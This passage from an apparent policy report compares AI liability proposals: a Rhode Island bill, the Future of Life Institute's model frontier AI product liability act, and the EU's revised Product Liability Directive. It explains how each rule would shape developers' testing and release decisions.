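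The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would base liability on the AI's conduct instead of the developer's. However careful the developer had been, it would be liable if its system did something that would count as negligence, an intentional wrong or a crime if an adult human did it. The developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that AI has no mental states.

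Under this rule, a court would only have to ask whether, say, a person who emptied the same bank accounts would have committed a crime, not how long a careful developer would have waited. But the rule doesn't apply if the user intended the harm, so a developer whose model helped a terrorist design a virus would face only ordinary negligence law. The bill also gives developers a complete defense, even against existing kinds of claims, if the AI met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. This could leave some victims worse off than they are now. For example, a developer that had ignored warnings about its medical chatbot would owe nothing for advice that a careful doctor might also have given.

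#### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has drafted a *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* that any state could adopt. The bill would define the most capable AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had altered the model in a way the developer couldn't reasonably foresee.

Victims would still have to show that the model was defective. A court would consider whether people could realistically stop the model, how well the developer protected it from theft and misuse, and how thorough and independent the testing was before release. Following regulations or industry practice wouldn't be a complete defense. The standard therefore lies between negligence and strict liability, and developers would take a legal risk by skipping a test.

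Several other provisions would increase what developers expect to pay. Developers would have to keep their test results and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could assume the worst if records were missing. Everyone from the developer to the deployer would be jointly and severally liable, and customers' promises to cover a developer's liability would be void. If these provisions gave a developer in the running example a three-in-four chance of paying the full 40, its expected liability would be 30, and it would abandon technologies with a risk above 14 percent instead of 33 percent. A state could keep the rules on evidence and correct this by limiting the developer's final share of the award and having a fund pay the rest.

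The bill would also apply to harm from models released before it took effect. This would give developers a reason to withdraw any that now look dangerous, though it would come too late to affect when they released them.

#### The European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It also makes cases easier to win, because courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The previous directive, from 1985, let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at €70 million or more, but the new one has no cap.

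The directive's main limit is the kind of harm it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It excludes purely financial losses, and property and data used only for work. If an AI failure closed Europe's banks and factories for a week, the directive would cover very little of the loss. It would cover much more of the harm from an AI-designed virus that killed thousands of people, if claimants could trace the virus to a model.

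Manufacturers also have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although countries can remove this defense for some products. The defense may greatly affect when firms release a technology. Suppose the best available test catches 80 percent of unsafe technologies and courts excuse developers for the rest. A developer that ran the test would then owe nothing for a catastrophe, so it would release any technology that passed, as it would under a negligence rule that requires only testing. The defense is hardest to justify when science is advancing quickly, because waiting a year might reveal the defect.

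The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims prove fault in claims that product liability doesn't cover. In February 2025 it announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses that lose money in an AI catastrophe will therefore depend on each member country's negligence and contract laws.
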